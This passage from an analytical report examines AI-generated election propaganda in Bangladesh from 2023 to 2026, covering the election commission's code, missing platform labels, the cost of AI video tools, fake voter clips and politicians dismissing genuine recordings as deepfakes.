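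Md. Ruhul Amin Mollick, the commission's public relations director, told Islam and Abrar that dishonest intent mainly meant spreading false information, and that criticism was acceptable if it contained no false or fabricated claims. Under that interpretation, the code allows more honest criticism than Shishir's ban would have. But that depends heavily on Mollick's interpretation, because a strict official could call almost any campaign video "biased".

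The other half of Shishir's proposal was a disclaimer, which the code did not clearly require. Jyotirmoy Barua, a Supreme Court lawyer, criticised the omission and said the commission still had time to make disclosure mandatory for the rest of the campaign. India's election commission had already required AI content to carry a label filling at least 10 percent of the frame during a state election in Bihar. A disclaimer rule would have been easier to apply than a test of dishonest intent, because once investigators know that a video is synthetic, they only have to look for the label.

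The code was also hard to enforce because much of the AI material came from outside the candidates' official social media accounts. Candidates had to give the commission details of those accounts in advance, according to Global Voices' *The social media battlefield*. None of the pages and profiles that The Daily Star monitored was an official party account. The reporters had to work out each page's allegiance from its 30 most recent posts, and two pages they classified as pro-Jamaat denied having any political ties. To apply section 16(g) to such a page, the commission would first have to show that the page was acting for a party or candidate.

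The election expert Abdul Alim saw no sign that the commission was taking action. In Prothom Alo's *AI-generated videos spread disinformation online, authorities yet to act*, he asked what would happen if someone used an AI video to announce that a candidate had withdrawn. Someone had already done this to Abdullah Nahid Nigar on election day in 2024.

### Missing labels

Even without a disclaimer in the code, the platforms had their own labelling rules. Meta began adding "Made with AI" labels to ordinary posts in May 2024, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2024* (2024). It applies them when it detects standard technical markers of AI in a file, or when the person posting the file discloses that it is AI-made. A video can therefore escape the label if it has no such marker and the person posting it doesn't disclose that it is AI-made.

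Islam and Abrar checked how this worked during the first 15 days of January 2026. They followed 21 Facebook pages and profiles that regularly posted AI videos, along with their associated YouTube and TikTok accounts:

| Platform | AI videos checked | Share without an AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 576 | 60% |
| YouTube | 181 | 94.48% |
| TikTok | 50 | 100% |

The TikTok figure comes from only two accounts, and the researchers picked pages already known for AI videos, so the percentages do not describe the platforms as a whole. They are still poor results for material that was fairly easy to find. The same page might have a label on one video and none on another, equally synthetic one. Facebook's labels appeared only in the main app, not on computers or on Facebook Lite, a version for cheaper phones and slow connections.

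A legally required disclaimer probably wouldn't have fixed this without enforcement. YouTube already required people to disclose realistic synthetic content, but 171 of the 181 videos were uploaded without a label.

Many viewers took the invented speakers for real people. One commenter wrote "Thank you uncle" under an AI video of an old man promising to vote for the BNP. Miraj Ahmed Chowdhury of Digitally Right told The Daily Star that the police could not solve this and that voters needed to learn that what they see online isn't always real. He thought the platforms were technically able to detect coordinated inauthentic behaviour, but questioned their will to enforce their policies. After the BNP won the election, the prime minister's information adviser, Zahed Ur Rahman, said in September 2026 that legal protection alone could not stop misinformation and called for more social and political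 awareness, according to The Bangladesh Today's *Zahed for developing social, political awareness to prevent misinformation* (2026).

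## Did cheap AI tools make propaganda cheaper?

The low price of AI video tools supports the view that they made propaganda cheaper. HeyGen, whose avatar "Edward" read the "World News" clip, let customers make videos for as little as $24 a month, Parkin reported in December 2023. Miraj Ahmed Chowdhury of Digitally Right told him that the threat came from tools that let people produce false material "at a mass scale".

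Fahmidul Huq's observation that deepfakes used to be expensive and slow to make supports the same case. He told Dhaka Tribune in 2025 that misleading the public would now become very easy. But a HeyGen subscription only covers making the video, and propagandists also have to get people to watch it and believe it.

### The cost of a clip

Nobody has published what the BD Politico clip cost. As an illustration, a customer who pays $24 for a month spends $24 per clip if they make one, $2.40 if they make ten, and 80 cents if they make thirty. The saving therefore depends on making many videos, and only one AI presenter clip from this campaign is on record.

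The real price may have been slightly higher. HeyGen now charges $29 a month, or $24 a month to customers who pay annually, according to HeyGen's *The leading AI video generator*. Parkin did not say whether his figure assumed monthly or annual billing. Either amount is trivial for a political party, and HeyGen now also has a free plan that allows three watermarked videos a month, each up to a minute long.

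The sums also leave out labour. Someone has to write the script, check how the avatar pronounces it and add the pictures of rioting. If that takes two hours per clip, thirty clips take sixty hours, and the wages could easily exceed the software bill. The writer can save time by using a language model, as the operator in Gaibandha did for fake news stories.

It is also unclear what the $24 replaced. Huq's comparison fits the videos of Rashed Iqbal Khan and Tarique Rahman, because faking a real politician once took specialist skill. It doesn't fit the fake newsreaders, because anyone could already hire a person to read a script, as the operation in Pakistan had done. A performer and a studio would almost certainly have cost more than $24, but no published account gives a Bangladeshi price. Using AI also avoided the risk that a hired performer would reveal the client to a reporter.

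Research outside Bangladesh supports the idea that AI saves propagandists work. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) examined India and Taiwan and found that AI helped people work across languages and formats and evade detection. Deception was not the main reason for using it. Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious, because this reduced their legal and reputational risks.

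### Getting people to watch and believe it

Meta listed the name BD Politico under a Bangladeshi network with about 3.4 million followers. In the same report, Franklin and colleagues described Chinese, Croatian, Iranian and Israeli networks, each with between 100 and 2,700 followers on its pages. Two of these small networks used AI-generated material. The Chinese network shared posters for an invented Sikh activist movement, and the Israeli network left AI-written comments on news organisations' pages, where real users often replied that the comments were propaganda.

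Meta's description of the Bangladeshi network does not mention AI. Comparing the network's audience with those of the other networks is crude, because Meta caught several of them before they could build an audience. Still, the Bangladeshi pages probably won most of their followers by older methods, such as posing as news outlets and posting constantly in Bengali. Those methods take staff and time, and using an avatar does little to reduce either.

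Weak enforcement by the platforms may have saved the propagandists more money than AI did. A page that stays up keeps its followers, and every new video reaches them for free. Chowdhury told Parkin that a platform's attention to a country depends on the country's importance as a market, which would make Bangladesh a fairly safe place to build such a page.

A cheap avatar does not guarantee credibility. The fake columnists claimed university affiliations to appear credible, and the "World News" clip tried to do so by imitating television news. The Record's *Deepfake news anchors spread Chinese propaganda on social media* reported Graphika's judgement that the Wolf News videos were low-quality and probably had little impact.

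### Evidence against a large effect in 2023

Chowdhury was warning about future mass production. In late 2023, he still considered AI disinformation in Bangladesh experimental. Toma similarly said later that the January 2024 election had only a handful of AI incidents, and many more manipulated images, misleading videos and false texts.

Demand for disinformation of any kind may also have been lower. Global Voices reported in July 2024 that there had been less political disinformation online than experts predicted, possibly because of the opposition boycott. A ruling party has less reason to win over voters when its main rival isn't standing. The 2024 election is therefore a poor test of cheap AI tools, because their users might have made many more videos in a close contest.

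Meta's evidence supports the same conclusion, but it is mostly about detection rather than cost. In May 2024, Franklin and colleagues wrote that they had seen no new AI tactic that would impede the company's removal of covert networks. A propagandist could save a great deal of money on videos and still get caught through fake accounts. Mike Dvilyanski, Meta's head of threat investigations, acknowledged that AI might let the networks make content faster or in greater volume, according to NDTV's *Meta Identifies Networks Pushing Deceptive Content Likely Generated By AI*.

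In December 2024, Meta's president of global affairs, Clegg (2024), wrote in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* that covert networks had made only "incremental" gains in productivity and content from generative AI. He also reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 percent of all fact-checked misinformation during that year's major elections, including Bangladesh's.

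Clegg did not break the 1 percent figure down by country, so much larger elections could mask a higher share in Bangladesh. The figure also depends on fact-checkers recognising AI content, which was harder outside English because detection tools were weaker. Meta had an interest in reporting that its defences were working. Even so, Clegg, Chowdhury and Toma all describe AI as a minor part of the problem at that point.

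### Fake talk shows from old footage

Cheap editing can attract viewers without an AI presenter, as it did with the doctored talk shows of March 2025. Toma found in *YouTube fuels fake talk show boom as real voices lose ground* that their editors took material from television programmes, Facebook broadcasts and stolen audio, then cropped or enlarged the pictures and changed the backgrounds.

Some of this work was crude. One video from that spring showed Hasina and Khaleda Zia, her rival and also a former prime minister, in a discussion hosted by Khaled Muhiuddin, a well-known presenter. Hasina's voice drifted out of sync with her lips, and the host's gestures visibly looped. The video still got more than 200,000 views on Facebook and another 135,000 on YouTube.

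About 90 percent of the 288 videos carried adverts, so some of their makers may have earned money. Toma's team identified the adverts by looking for an advertising marker in each page's source code. The marker shows that YouTube ran adverts but does not prove that the uploader received a share of the revenue, which is typically about 55 percent for members of YouTube's partner programme. If a channel does get paid, that income can cover the cost of making a fake video.

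In the same article, Shishir said some creators might be exploiting hostility to the interim government for profit by making more videos that criticised it. He also thought a political group might be amplifying the same message for its own advantage. Forty percent of the videos attacked the interim government, which fits either explanation.

Toma found the channels by searching for Muhiuddin's name, so her sample overrepresents fakes that used him and cannot show how common such videos were on YouTube. She also did not measure how long the videos took to make. Avatar clips might well have been quicker to produce, but these channels did not need them.

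### From AI presenters to invented voters

Google released Veo 3 in May 2025, and by mid-June AI campaign videos were filling Bangladeshi Facebook feeds. Their makers no longer had to pick a presenter from a catalogue, as HeyGen's customers had in 2023. Most clips lasted eight seconds, and the makers often joined several together. HeyGen now includes a version of Veo in its $49 plan.

The new videos also differed in purpose, using a series of fake voters to make a party look popular rather than a fake newsreader to make a claim look like independent reporting. Supporters of Jamaat-e-Islami posted clips of rickshaw pullers, fruit sellers, professionals and Hindu women who all backed the party. Toma thought the aim was to make a conservative Islamic party seem accepted by every part of society. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI non-profit Humane Intelligence, reviewed samples for Toma and considered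 them more dangerous than familiar deepfakes because people are less wary of them.

The known videos of 2023 all helped the government, but low prices helped any side that wanted to use the tools, and by 2025 several did. BNP supporters answered Jamaat's clips within a couple of days, and supporters of the student-led National Citizen Party and of Islami Andolon Bangladesh, another Islamic party, joined in. Awami League supporters used the same kind of video to call for a boycott.

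Jamaat's media chief, Ahsanul Mahboob Zubair, told Dismislab that the videos did not come from an organised campaign, and the page behind many of them said the same. But accounts tied to senior Jamaat figures shared them. If the makers were volunteers, the videos are better evidence for the cost argument than anything from 2023, because people without a party budget could produce campaign videos that reached millions. Some partisans did not need to make their own, as pro-Awami League pages reposted attacks on the BNP and Jamaat that other parties' supporters had made.

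Campaigns may respond to cheaper videos by buying more of them, so their budgets won't necessarily shrink. Toma cites an estimate that Indian parties and candidates spent around $50 million on AI content before the 2024 national election, much of it through local start-ups.

### How much AI video was there by 2026?

Toma's first sample consisted of 70 videos with more than 23 million views, or about 328,000 each. That is about 27 times the fake talk shows' average of 12,000, but the difference doesn't show how much AI increased a video's popularity. Toma collected every AI campaign video that appeared on her public Facebook feeds between 18 and 28 June 2025 and removed duplicates. Popular videos are more likely to appear in a feed, so the sample probably missed many that hardly anyone saw. A few hits also raised the average, including an attack on the BNP with 3.5 million views.

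Islam and Abrar counted more than 800 AI videos in the first half of January 2026, but they added up uploads on three platforms, so a video posted on all three was counted three times. The total also included some videos that were not about the election.

Their Facebook figures are more useful as a measure of output. The 21 pages in the study, all chosen because they regularly used AI video, posted nearly two such videos a day each. One page's administrator, who ran two others in the study, denied a direct financial motive but said the pages earned income. Another page, styled as a television channel called Uttorbongo Television, had posted 35 videos that Dismislab judged to be AI-generated or AI-edited, according to *They look like voters. They're AI* (Rabbi, 2026). This output is much closer to the mass production that Miraj Ahmed Chowdhury had feared.

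AI still accounted for a minority of the false claims that fact-checkers examined in 2025. *The rise of AI, familiar faces in disinformation headlines, and unfamiliar actors* (Raso, 2026) reports that AI was involved in 417 of 4,131 distinct false claims, or about one in ten. Those claims covered all topics, including disasters and foreign wars, although the paper's opening sentence seems to apply the one-in-ten figure to political fact-checks. Raso does not say how many of the 417 were political.

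He compiled the figure from nine fact-checking organisations, including AFP and Shishir's outlet, The Dissent, and counted each claim once even if several had checked it. The total had risen by 964 since 2024. Even if there had been no AI cases in 2024, the 417 AI cases would account for less than half of that increase. Fact-checkers also choose what to investigate, so their reports are not a random sample of what people see.

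Older methods remained common. Graphic cards made up 21 percent of the false claims, and about three-quarters of these cards imitated established news outlets. An ordinary picture editor is enough to make one. In December 2025, as the election approached, misinformation appeared on such cards more often than in video.

BanglaFact's *AI-Generated Online Content Targeting Political Parties, Government, and Security Forces* (2025) examined 71 items from July to September 2025, 57 of them videos and 14 mainly images. The researchers deliberately chose items they thought likely to have political or social influence, mostly from published fact-checks, and had to leave out videos that had disappeared. The sample can illustrate what AI propaganda was about, but it can't show how much propaganda was made with AI, because every item was. The finding that 68 percent of the party material concerned the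 Awami League is based on only 35 items.

Despite these weaknesses, the studies leave little doubt that AI video was rare in the 2024 election and a routine campaign method in the next one. Cheap tools are a likely cause, but picture quality improved at about the same time, and the later election was a real contest between parties.

### Views and persuasion

In January 2026 Prothom Alo found an AI clip of a man in army uniform with more than a million views, and another, of a woman with one arm, with nearly a million. View counts don't measure whether viewers believed a video, let alone whether they changed their vote, and Prothom Alo noted that nobody had researched what share of viewers believed such videos.

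Sumon Rahman, the journalism professor, told Islam and Abrar that the videos would undoubtedly affect voters, because people readily believe and share whatever favours their side. But his reasoning suggests that much of the effect would be on people who had already chosen a party. Such videos might make supporters angrier or more likely to vote without converting many opponents.

Global Voices described a study of 72 AI cases from December 2025 to February 2026, many of them still images or edited news cards. Forty-seven targeted the BNP, which then won the election by a landslide. The attacks did not prevent its victory, but they may have reduced its vote. The likely winner is also the most obvious target, so the result doesn't show whether the attacks had an effect.

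### Dismissing real evidence as AI

Sabhanaz Rashid Diya of the Tech Global Institute worried less about the fake videos than about politicians dismissing genuine evidence as AI-made. "It's easy for a politician to say, 'This is deepfake'," she told Parkin. Making that claim costs even less than a HeyGen subscription, because the politician doesn't have to make anything, and the claim becomes more plausible as the public sees more fakes.

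In August 2025, a tribunal was trying Hasina for crimes against humanity during the 2024 protests. While cross-examining a television journalist, her state-appointed lawyer, Md. Amir Hossain, alleged that footage of the killing of Abu Sayed was made with AI, according to The Daily Observer's *Hasina's lawyer claims Abu Sayeed killing video was AI-generated* (2025). The journalist denied it, and the newspaper reported no technical evidence from the lawyer. That November, The Business Standard called the dismissal of genuine material as AI a "particularly dangerous trend".

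Phone recordings of Hasina raised the same question. Prothom Alo's *Sheikh Hasina personally approved use of lethal weapons in July* reported that an Awami League spokesperson said the party could not confirm that audio verified by the BBC was authentic. This was more cautious than calling it fake. The tribunal later accepted recordings of her calls after police forensic experts found them genuine and not AI-generated, according to Prothom Alo's *Sheikh Hasina ordered use of drones, helicopter, lethal weapons to kill*. The tribunal convicted her and sentenced her to death.

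The police laboratory belonged to the state, whose government had replaced Hasina's, so an outside check was valuable. Diya's own Tech Global Institute checked a recording of a call between Hasina and the then mayor of Dhaka South and found it authentic, according to The Daily Star's *July uprising*. Doubts about AI did not keep the recordings out of court. It is unknown whether those doubts persuaded Hasina's supporters to disregard the recordings, so Diya's claim that this is the greater danger remains a plausible prediction.
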